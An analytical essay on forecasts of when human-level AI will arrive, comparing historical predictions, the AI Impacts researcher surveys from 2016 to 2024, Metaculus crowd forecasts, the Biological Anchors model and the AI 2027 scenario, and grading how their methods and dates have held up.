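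AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a separate flaw in the comparison with failed predictions, which is that short-range predictions fail first. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 one person predicted AI in 10 years, another in 20 and another in 30. By the end of 2010, six of these nine predictions would have failed. Half of those six would be ten-year predictions, compared with a third of all nine. Failed predictions should therefore look shorter-range than the full set. If they look the same, recent forecasters have probably been predicting AI in fewer years than earlier ones did, which doesn't suggest that they are repeating old mistakes. However, a direct comparison found that people predicted AI in a similar number of years before and after 2000.

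Even without these errors, similar charts for experts and laypeople would have proved less than they seemed to. Armstrong and Sotala's charts showed how many years away each prediction put human-level AI, but not when people made the prediction. Suppose that experts said "40 years" in 1990 and "20 years" in 2010, while laypeople said "20 years" in 1990 and "40 years" in 2010. The two charts would be identical, even though the experts named 2030 both times and the laypeople moved from 2010 to 2050. If both groups had named the same dates, the experts would have had no edge over the public, but both might still have beaten an ignorance prior. For example, journalists who repeat researchers' predictions will give the same dates, however much the researchers know.

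The wide disagreement among forecasters is a more robust result. If two experts give dates fifty years apart, at least one of them will be wrong by 25 years or more. That is a good reason not to rely on any single expert's date, though the median of a large group could still be reasonable.

This collection supports only limited conclusions because of whose predictions are in it. According to Muehlhauser, about 70% of the 65 predictions came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. People with exciting views are also more likely to publish them. When AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later. The earliest statements were the most extreme. All six from before 1980 put AI closer than the collection's median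 of 30 years away. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of all six falling below the median would have been 1.6%.

### The 2012–13 poll

Asking a defined group of people avoids some of these problems. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, invited about 550 people to say by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. This was the poll that used the weaker definition of HLMI, which covers most professions and not every task. These were the median answers:

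| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

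The overall median of 2040 largely reflects the answers of people from the AGI conferences, who supplied 42% of the replies. The other three groups had medians of 2048 to 2050. The medians leave out people who answered "never", as 4% did when asked when the chance would reach 50%, and 16% did when asked about 90%.

People who thought the subject misguided may have been less likely to reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of AI, refused and called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents by email to learn whether their views differed, but only three answered. Those three gave no sign that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but three people are too few to establish this. Müller and Bostrom wrote that they aimed to "gauge the perception", not to get well-founded predictions.

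Even so, the respondents' forecasts differed from an ignorance prior such as Laplace's rule. Counting from 1956, the rule would have given HLMI a 15% chance by 2022, 33% by 2040 and 53% by 2075, while the median respondent gave 10%, 50% and 90%. Only the first of those dates has passed. HLMI had not arrived by then, so the respondents' forecast scores better than the rule's, but by less than a tenth of a bit on a logarithmic score.

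## Surveys of AI researchers on the date of human-level AI, 2016 to 2024

The 2012–13 poll reached 170 people, many of them from conferences about AGI. Grace's project, AI Impacts, has since asked researchers who had published mainstream AI papers almost the same questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Because it worded some questions in more than one way and repeated its questions, we can check whether the answers agree and how they change over time.

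### How the surveys work

AI Impacts invites people who recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 and 2022 it drew them from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and wrote to about 20,000 people. It tries to avoid attracting only people with strong views, so the 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and offered payment, typically $50.

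AI Impacts collected the newest results in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. The response rate was 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023.

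Each respondent answers only some of the questions. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about HLMI and 774 answered the one about full automation of labour. Half estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI or full automation to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, or of full automation within 10, 20 and 50 years.

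Three points are not a full forecast, so AI Impacts fits a curve to them. It uses the gamma distribution, which has two adjustable numbers and a long tail to the right, and picks the curve that minimizes

Σ (pᵢ − F(tᵢ))²

Here pᵢ is the probability the respondent gave for year tᵢ, and F(tᵢ) is the curve's probability for the same year. AI Impacts then averages all respondents' curves year by year. If five respondents' curves put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 5%, 10%, 30%, 60% and 95%, the pooled forecast for 2040 is 40%.

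The headline date is the year in which the pooled curve reaches 50%. This can differ from the date that the middle respondent named.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI, 50% chance | Years away | Full automation, 50% chance | Gap between the two dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 69 |
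| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 56 |

Some of these dates vary by a year or two between versions of the analysis. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which covers the 2022 and 2023 surveys, gives 2060 as the 2022 survey's date for HLMI and 2136 as the 2016 survey's date for full automation.

### Tasks and occupations

The gap between the two dates is the most obvious problem with these surveys. In 2023, one group of respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2047, while another group, chosen at random from the same researchers, gave them only about a 20% chance of being able to do every occupation by 2051.

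Grace and her co-authors do not know why, but they list several possible causes in the paper's preprint (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). One is that people misread the second question. Both questions told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", but some may have given the date when they expect machines to actually take over every job. Sarma and colleagues make a similar mistake when they describe the full-automation date as requiring economic deployment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggests in *AI Impacts Survey* that the whole difference could come from people expecting humans to keep AI out of at least one job.

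Respondents may also picture physical work when they think about occupations but not when they think about tasks. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the full-automation question, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last automated. They most often chose occupations in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences. People who have just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than people thinking about tasks in general.

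Respondents to the 2023 survey also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median respondent's area would reach human level in 19 years, much closer to the 24 years forecast for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. This is only weak support for the HLMI date. HLMI requires every area to reach human level, so it should come later than the median area. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that progress will not speed up, although 60% of respondents said it had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, and only 17% said it had been slower.

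Whatever the cause, the difference between the two wordings is large enough to matter for scoring. Suppose both questions are about the same event, and two people forecast whether it will happen by 2051, one using the HLMI answers (about 50%) and the other using the full-automation answers (about 20%). If it happens, the first person will score about 1.3 bits better, and if it doesn't, the second will score about 0.7 bits better. Both differences are larger than the average of about 0.3 bits per question by which Tetlock's nuclear specialists beat the base rate, and that was the topic where expertise helped most.

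The inconsistency is between the answers of different people. Each respondent saw only one of the two questions, so none could notice the conflict. Many would probably have brought their answers closer together if they had seen both.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts found another framing effect, which depended on whether it asked for a number of years or a probability. In 2023, when it asked some respondents how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI, the median answer was 20. When it asked others for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the median answer was 30%, and their median reached 50% only at 40 years.

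After curve fitting, the forecast date of human-level AI was 17 years away for people asked to name years and 34 years away for people asked to give probabilities. The same pattern appeared in 2016 and 2022. One plausible reason is that people asked about 10, 20 and 40 years assume these cover the reasonable range, and save some probability for the last one. Nobody knows which format produces more accurate answers, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight.

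This makes it hard to attach much meaning to a particular year such as 2047. Changing the question format moved the date by 17 years, more than the roughly 13 years that developments in AI moved it between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Comparisons between surveys are more reliable, because AI Impacts uses the same mix of formats each time. Even the format that gives later dates put HLMI 34 years away in 2023, compared with 37 years for both formats combined in 2022.

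### What happens when someone else analyses the answers

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 survey to see how much the results depended on the choices described above.

The gamma curve fit many individuals' answers poorly. It has two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through three points. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve implied 99.98%. Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. But when he replaced the gamma distribution with a flexible curve that matches all three points exactly, the pooled forecast hardly changed.

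How the individual forecasts are combined matters more, especially for the tails. AI Impacts takes the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year, while Adamczewski takes the median. If three people in ten think an event has almost no chance of happening before 2500, the mean can't rise much above 70% until then, however confident the other seven are, but the median can reach 95%. Averaging the years people gave would be worse, because some gave enormous numbers. When asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of full automation, the mean answer was about 784,000 and the median was 70.

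Adamczewski also combined the HLMI and full-automation answers, since he regards them as two versions of one question. In his analysis the results were:

| Answers used | Pooling | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, weighted equally | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 80% date in the last row is earlier than in either of the other two, even though it uses the same answers, because of the switch to the median, in which Adamczewski has very little confidence. Nearly all of the 26-year change in the 50% date, from 2047 to 2073, comes from including the people who had answered about occupations. When he kept the two questions apart, his methods gave 50% dates very similar to the original ones.

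Most readers have heard only the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either date. Six of them gave only the HLMI date, and the seventh also gave the date for full automation.

The re-analysis also shows wide disagreement among respondents. The middle half gave anything from a 1% to a 60% chance that machines would be able to do all tasks or occupations by 2048. Some of that spread comes from differences in question wording, but much remains among people who answered the same question. When asked how many years it would take for HLMI to become 50% likely, 15% said seven or fewer and 15% said 50 or more. The probabilities given for full automation by 2080 or 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%, so a pooled forecast of about 40% would match almost nobody's opinion.

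The researchers seem not to realize how much their forecasts differ. Grace and colleagues report that 44% thought their expectations for HLMI differed little from a typical colleague's, and only 10% thought they differed a lot.

Charts of the results can make researchers seem to agree more than they do, because they show a narrow band around the pooled curve. The band shows how precisely the survey measured the average opinion, and it shrank in 2023 because more people answered. According to Adamczewski, a band that contained 95% of individual forecasts would cover almost the entire chart.

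### Why the date keeps getting closer

The forecast distance to HLMI fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years, whereas under Platt's Law it would have stayed constant. If the forecast date had not changed, the distance would have fallen only to 37 years, so the other 19 years came from revision. Under Laplace's rule, counting from 1956, the even-odds date would have moved later over the same period, from 2077 to 2093. The researchers' date moved earlier, so they were reacting to more than the fact that HLMI had not arrived yet.

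The HLMI dates make the trend look more consistent than it is. The date for full automation moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022 before it started to move earlier. Of the 18 specific tasks that AI Impacts asked about in 2016, 15 had later dates in the next two surveys. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had already put HLMI at 2040 in 2012–13, though that poll used a weaker definition and a different kind of sample.

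Repeated revisions in one direction are a sign of error if they were predictable, but we would expect a good forecaster to make large revisions after surprising news. A forecaster's probability should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to give later. Suppose she gives an event a 40% chance of happening by 2050. She may think there is a 40% chance that next year's news will raise her forecast to 70% and a 60% chance that it will lower it to 20%, which averages to 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%. But if she is already confident that she will say 60% next year, she should say 60% now.

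The big change between 2022 and 2023 looks like a response to news. The 2022 survey closed in August, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November and GPT-4 the following March. In 14 months, the HLMI date moved by roughly the number of years that separates the two question formats. Nobody could have predicted the direction from the results up to 2022, because the HLMI date had barely changed in the previous six years and the full-automation date had moved the opposite way.

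The 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys was also a smaller change of opinion than it sounds. The 2022 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. A straight line between those points gives about 33% by 2047, and the real curve probably ran a little higher. The 2023 respondents gave 50% by 2047, so the probability for that year rose by about 10 to 17 percentage points. When people spread their probability over many decades, a modest change in probability moves the 50% date a long way. This makes the jump easier to defend as a reaction to news, but it also means the 50% date was never very firmly fixed.

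The further five-year move in 2024 is harder to interpret. It may reflect new progress during that year, or researchers may have been slow to absorb what they had already seen. If they are slow, the next survey will probably show an earlier date too, and readers already have reason to expect a date before 2042. Todd's finding that AI experts expected too little progress over a recent 18-month period is some evidence that they are slow.

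The researchers who answered also changed between surveys. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years, so many of the 2023 respondents could not have taken part in 2016. Part of the revision may come from newcomers with different expectations rather than from people changing their minds. The switch from two venues to six in 2023 explains little, because researchers who had published at the original two gave answers very similar to everyone else's.

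In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% said AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. This is the newest poll, but it can't extend the 2016 to 2024 series because it is much smaller and used a looser definition.

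### Who answered, and who didn't

The low response rates have drawn criticism. A reader commenting under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace replies that 15% is normal for a survey this large, and that a similar survey in 2025 got 4%. About 95% of the people who started the 2023 survey finished it, so few can have quit because the questions annoyed them. People who had studied in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, and they expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the others. A representative sample would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier date.

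Grace and colleagues also point out that only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people. This is good evidence that activists did not dominate the survey, but it is less reassuring about the quality of the forecasts. The rest were experts on AI who had not thought extensively about the question, and respondents spent only about a quarter of an hour on the whole survey, which may be why the wording affected their answers so much.

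The most important missing respondents are probably researchers at the leading AI companies. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks they are under-represented because their employers publish less and less at the venues it samples from. Their views do seem to differ from those of academics. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in 2025, and found the academics more sceptical that AI would speed up its own development explosively. Including more company researchers would probably make the survey's dates earlier, but it is less clear that it would make them more accurate. These researchers can see unreleased models, but people who expect AGI soon are more likely to join such companies, and their employers benefit when others share that expectation.

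Grace lists among the survey's main weaknesses that experts' predictions are "inconsistent and unreliable", but argues that they are still useful. Governments have to decide now whether to regulate AI or speed it up, and any decision relies on somebody's guess about the future. Grace would rather it relied on the stated guesses of thousands of researchers than on the unstated guess of the official in charge. That is a good reason to run the surveys, but it isn't evidence that the researchers guess the date better than a simple baseline would.

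## Dates from crowds and models: Metaculus, Biological Anchors and AI 2027

Few of the researchers in these surveys had thought hard about when human-level AI might arrive. Other people have worked on the question for months, or have returned to it for years on a website that publishes their scores. If the researchers' dates are unreliable for lack of thought, more effort should produce better ones, and so should a model that breaks the question into measurable parts.

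### A crowd that keeps score

Metaculus is a site where anyone can make forecasts, and it scores them once the outcomes are known. Two of its most popular questions are about when someone will announce a general AI system. The easier one requires a system that can pass the SAT, interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. The harder one requires a system that can build a Lego model, do well in programming interviews and handle expert-level questions in every field. For both, the system must also pass a Turing test and explain its choices.

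Alexander traced the median date for the easier question up to 2023. It began at 2055 and fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2020. It then rose by about 15 years, for no reason that Alexander could find. Around April 2022 it fell again, further than before, and it changed little when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out.

Most forecasters attributed the 2022 drop to a Google paper on PaLM, a language model much like GPT-3 but trained with more computing power. One wrote that Google could now turn its funds into smarter AI "in an almost fully automatic manner". Another admitted that such results had been predictable, but argued that they "still remove uncertainty".

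That defence is stronger than it may seem. Suppose a forecaster is 70% sure that bigger models will keep improving, and gives general AI a 60% chance of arriving by 2035 if they do and a 10% chance if they don't. Her overall forecast is 45%. If a paper made her certain that they will keep improving, her forecast would rise to 60%, and her median date would move from after 2035 to before it.

It doesn't explain why the date rose by 15 years in between. Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, suggested that big news often just prompts people to reconsider a question they have neglected. He himself had not forecast on this question for two years. If he is right, the timing of a swing depends partly on when people were paying attention.

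The crowd reacted sooner than the researchers. The researchers' HLMI date had still hardly moved when AI Impacts' 2022 survey closed, about four months after the PaLM paper.

Over four years, the crowd's median forecast on the harder question fell from 50 years away to five, according to 80,000 Hours. The median date has moved little since then. In Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), the median was April 2030 when about 1,500 people had forecast. In 2026, with about 1,900 forecasters, it was November 2030, with half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036. The median for the easier question was June 2028 in Metaculus figures from about the middle of 2026, and September 2027 in a later reading.

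Nobody can score these dates yet, but Metaculus has a record on AI questions that have closed. Grilo (2023), in *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors*, compared it with a version of Laplace's rule that uses the share of earlier questions in the same category with the answer "yes". If 30 out of 98 earlier questions had that answer, the rule gives the next one (30 + 1)/(98 + 2), or 31%. These were the Brier scores:

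| Questions | Laplace's rule | Community median | Weighted forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 0.248 | 0.210 | 0.160 |
| All | 0.247 | 0.127 | 0.122 |

The weighted forecast, which gives more influence to people with good records, beat the rule by 0.088 on AI questions and by 0.125 on all questions. Its gain on AI questions was therefore about 70% of its overall gain. (Alexander's article gives the gains as 0.88 and 1.25, both ten times too large.)

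The dates above come from the community median, which did much worse on AI. It beat the rule by 0.038 on AI questions, compared with 0.120 on all questions. Grilo notes that one would also score 0.210 by giving a 54% chance to everything that happens and 46% to everything that doesn't. Even that score overstates the community's foresight, because it covers each question's whole life, including the last days, when the answer may be nearly obvious. A tenth of the way through a question's life, the community's score on AI questions was 0.226.

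Staff at Metaculus reached a more favourable conclusion from 88 AI questions with numerical answers. On a measure that averages the Brier score over every possible cut-off, the community scored 0.096, better than the 0.172 for someone who spread their probability evenly over the permitted range. This is encouraging for forecasts of dates, which are questions of this type, but an even spread is a weak baseline because it ignores any trend.

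### Biological Anchors

Unlike a crowd's median, a model's date comes with an argument that readers can check. People have long used computing power to predict when human-level AI will arrive. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Moravec compared computers with the brain's processing speed in 1988 and predicted that AGI would arrive in 2010. In 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, used the same method and predicted the late 2020s.

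In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the charitable foundation Open Philanthropy, produced a much more detailed version known as Biological Anchors. The older forecasts had asked how much computation it would take to run a human-level system. Cotra asked how much it would take to train one. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, from Alexander's blog, sets out the calculation roughly as follows:

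1. Estimate how much computation the human brain does.
2. Estimate how much computation it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train a neural network that does as much.
3. Reduce that amount each year for algorithmic progress, because better methods get the same result from less computation.
4. Work out when somebody will be able and willing to pay for it, given that computation gets cheaper, the economy grows, and AI takes a larger share of investment.

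The second step is the most subjective, as *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* points out. Cotra used several "anchors" for it and took a weighted average. Some started from the human brain and differed in whether an AI would have to learn to plan seconds, weeks or years ahead. Another was the computation done by all animals over the course of evolution. Cotra also left some probability that no amount of computation would be enough.

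The last two steps combine into effective compute, which is the computation available multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, then

years to wait = log₁₀(compute needed ÷ compute available) / log₁₀(g)

Training GPT-3 had taken about 10²³ operations, and by Alexander's account Cotra's model required about 10¹² times as many. Her median date was 2052.

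That was earlier than the baseline from "semi-informative priors", a more elaborate method related to Laplace's rule. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, reviewed several forecasts and reported a median after 2100 for that baseline. Samotsvety, a team of experienced forecasters, gave 2043 using judgement alone.

In 2022 Cotra moved her own median forecast for transformative AI to 2040. GPT models had impressed her more than she expected, and she had also lowered the bar for what counted as transformative and corrected some inputs, including the price of computation in 2020. Alexander had hoped that an explicit model would keep a forecaster from being swayed by each year's news, and was disappointed that it hadn't.

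### One wrong growth rate

In early 2026 Alexander went back to the model to find out why its date looked about twenty years too late. His review, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, drew on John Crox's comparison of the model's inputs with Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra had come close on spending and the price of computation, so she had more or less foreseen the boom in data centres. But she had assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the actual figure was about 200%.

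Cotra based her estimate mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, equivalent to a 68% gain in efficiency each year. She lowered this figure because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on something as broad as human-level AI. Later research showed that progress is much slower on easy tasks, where people have already found most of the improvements, than at the frontier. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

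An example with a gap of twelve orders of magnitude in 2020 and constant growth shows how much one rate matters. *Takeoff speeds update* puts the original growth assumption at a factor of about 2.5 a year. If algorithmic progress is 30% a year, physical computation grows by a factor of about 1.9 a year.

| Assumption | Annual growth | Years to wait | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original rates | 2.5× | 30 | 2050 |
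| Algorithms improve by 68% a year, as in the study | 3.2× | 24 | 2044 |
| Algorithms improve by 200% a year | 5.8× | 16 | 2036 |
| Growth of physical computation corrected as well | 10.7× | 12 | 2032 |

Correcting algorithmic progress alone brings the date forward by 14 years. Cotra's downward adjustment accounts for about six of those years, and the study for the other eight. Alexander's review gives the original growth rate as 3.6 rather than 2.5. With 3.6, the same correction still brings the date forward by nine years, from 2042 to 2033.

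Mistakes about the compute needed have a fairly small effect on the date. At a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, an error of a factor of ten moves the date by two and a half years, and a factor of a thousand moves it by seven and a half. This is partly why Alexander could say that the strangest anchors made little difference. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, and the date hardly changes if one keeps only the human brain anchor with a planning horizon of hours to days.

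*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to the review, finds this unconvincing. Nematode worms account for more than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor, which the reply treats as a sign that the process generating the guesses had lost contact with reality. If so, the average of those guesses isn't reassuring, even if it looks sensible.

The reply also explains why rough estimates often work. If someone multiplies five guesses, each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically off by a factor of less than five. But this cancelling doesn't help enough if one guess is wildly wrong, and it helps much less with growth rates, because they compound. Someone who assumes growth of 1.3 times a year when the true rate is 3.0 will be off by a factor of about 80 billion after 30 years.

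Yudkowsky had objected in advance that some new way of building AI would make the calculation obsolete. Alexander thinks this hasn't happened, because the relation between computation and performance has mostly held. The reply disagrees, citing test-time compute, which lets a model work for longer on each answer. GPT-5 probably used no more than about ten times the training computation of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times more than the last. Part of the recent progress therefore came from something that Cotra's model did not measure. It is hard to say whether this counts as a new paradigm or a small correction.

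The model may have been wrong about more than one number. Alexander reports that when Crox put Epoch AI's figures into a successor model, which Tom Davidson published in 2023, it gave a date of 2030. *Takeoff speeds update* also reruns Davidson's model with Epoch AI's figures, and it shows the effect of each change separately. New growth rates alone moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Moving it to late 2028 also required an estimate that the AI of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. *Takeoff speeds update* acknowledges that this estimate is hard to ground in data.

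The most important input, how much computation human-level AI needs, also can't be tested until somebody builds such an AI, although Epoch AI can measure how fast computation and algorithms have improved. The corrected date of 2030 matches what many forecasters believed in early 2026, which is somewhat reassuring but doesn't test the forecast.

In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, a commenter suggested that social pressure may have determined Cotra's date: if she had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else until the answer sounded reasonable. Alexander replied that she had little choice about that rate, because the image-recognition study was the only close match in the literature. The commenter pointed out that Cotra's 2022 update contained about five changes that brought the date forward, none of them simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress,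 so a reasonable version of the model could have given an earlier date in 2020. Social pressure could therefore have affected her choices, but this isn't evidence that it did. Cotra's revision also came before ChatGPT made early dates fashionable.

In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made the more practical criticism that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for inputs such as algorithmic progress. He also guessed, correctly, that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed. The model was the most detailed of its time, but it gave human-level AI less than a 10% chance of arriving by around 2030, the typical forecast in early 2026. Laplace's rule, which uses no information about computers, would have given a 13% chance by 2030, counting from 1956, so it will have done better than the model if human-level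 AI does arrive by then.

### AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It describes in detail one path they found plausible for AI progress from 2025 through 2027, with many checkable predictions. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that they perhaps should have included more "crazy things", though any particular one would probably not happen.

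The forecast behind the scenario started from a trend in task length, measured by METR, a group that tests AI systems. Task length is the time a skilled person would need for the longest tasks that an AI can complete at a given success rate. The authors extended this trend to the point where AI would be a "superhuman coder". In their program, AI sped up AI research as it got closer to that point, which brought the next advances sooner. They ran the program many times, with inputs drawn from their estimates, to produce a range of dates.

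People who used this approach could still disagree widely. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-authored the timelines forecast, thought superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected.

A forecast like this depends heavily on the shape of the curve. In the same discussion of Bio Anchors, Alexander put task length at about six hours, doubling every five months. The doublings might keep coming at that rate, or each might take 10% less or 10% more time than the one before. The table shows how many months it would take to reach longer tasks in each case, counting a working year as 2,000 hours:

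| Task length needed | Each doubling 10% shorter | Steady doublings | Each doubling 10% longer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One month of work | 20 months | 24 months | 29 months |
| One year of work | 29 months | 42 months | 61 months |
| 100 years of work | 40 months | 75 months | 159 months |

After two doublings, the outer curves are only half a month from the middle one, so they are hard to distinguish using a short, noisy record. But the first curve reaches tasks of any length within 50 months, because its shrinking doubling times add up to 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50. Anyone who chooses it has largely assumed an early date. The fit to past data is not a good reason to choose it, though there may be others, such as AI starting to speed up AI research.

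The authors do expect this kind of accelerating growth. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added a version of their model that depends less on the acceleration. It is based on uplift, which is how much AI speeds up people's coding. They consider the level of uplift that corresponds to full automation of coding much less uncertain than the corresponding task length. The combined forecast still rests on judgement, because each author decides how much weight to give each of three methods.

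In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that the quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the pace predicted in AI 2027. By August, the project estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of that pace. At those speeds, something the scenario placed in April 2027, two years after its publication, would arrive between about July 2027 and February 2028.

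This is a good result for a scenario that many people found absurdly fast. But the authors graded it themselves, and we can't tell from a pace of 70–90% whether simply extending existing trends would have come closer. Events so far also mostly test the early part of the scenario. It could get 2025 and 2026 nearly right and still be badly wrong about how much AI will speed up its own development, which its later dates depend on.

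The grading found a specific mistake. AI Futures Project now thinks it overestimated uplift in early 2025. It made that estimate before METR published a study which found that AI slowed programmers down. Its estimate for late 2025 is about the same as its original estimate for early 2025, so it expected this level of uplift, the input that drives the feedback loop, most of a year too early.

The dates have kept moving even after such errors were found. Kokotajlo forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. At the end of 2025, his median was late 2029. Three months later it was mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). That is a shift of more than a year, which is large for an event he had expected in about four years.

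The advantage of the models is that other people can correct them piece by piece. Anyone who doubted Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress could change it and see how the date changed, and within two years Hobbhahn had identified that figure as too low. The Metaculus date moved back up by 15 years after GPT-3, but nobody can learn much from that because nobody can say which belief caused it. For someone who only wants to know the year, though, the most careful model of 2020 was no more reliable than Samotsvety's unaided judgement, which gave a date nine years earlier.

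## Researchers' predictions of specific AI milestones

The AI Impacts surveys also asked researchers when AI would master particular tasks, such as writing a school history essay, folding laundry and matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students. Researchers expected most of the milestones to come much sooner than HLMI. The 2016 and 2022 surveys covered 32 milestones, and the 2023 survey added seven. In 2016 the median answers ranged from 3 to 50 years ahead, and many of them can now be checked.

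AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked each respondent about four tasks, which gave about 250 estimates per task. Respondents estimated when each task would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. A task can therefore become feasible up to a year before anyone does it, and possibly much earlier if no lab is interested in it.

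### Alexander's grading

In June 2023, Alexander judged which of the 32 milestones AI had reached and when. He compared each result with the year by which the median respondent gave AI a 50% chance of reaching that milestone.

The 2016 survey came out well. By his count, the researchers had put six milestones too late and six too early, so they showed no consistent bias. They had predicted the history essay for 2023, which was the year he gave for it. Only one outcome fell outside the range between a milestone's 10% and 90% dates. The researchers had been 90% sure that by 2023 AI would beat the best human players of Angry Birds, a game about knocking down towers with a catapult, and it hadn't. (He calls this range a 90% interval, but it leaves out 10% on each side, so it should contain only 80% of outcomes.)

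The 2022 survey used the same questions, mostly with new respondents, and its forecasts were much less accurate. All nine milestones that had arrived came before their median dates, and eight of them came before even their 10% dates.

AI had reached three of the nine milestones before AI Impacts sent out the survey. The poker program Pluribus beat professionals, including a World Series of Poker champion, in 2019, but in 2022 the median researcher expected AI to become good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. By 2021 AI could also sort unfamiliar images into groups and write simple Python programs, and the researchers predicted both for 2025.

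Perhaps the respondents assumed that nobody would ask about something AI could already do, and so concluded that they had misunderstood the question. Alexander checked this using five milestones that he credited ChatGPT with reaching. ChatGPT came out within four months of the survey closing, but the researchers had expected these milestones to take between four and ten years, much like other hard tasks. The right answer under the survey's definition of "feasible" was zero years, because OpenAI needed less than a year to reach them.

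The researchers were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would reach the milestones. The correlation between the predicted and actual orders was only 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

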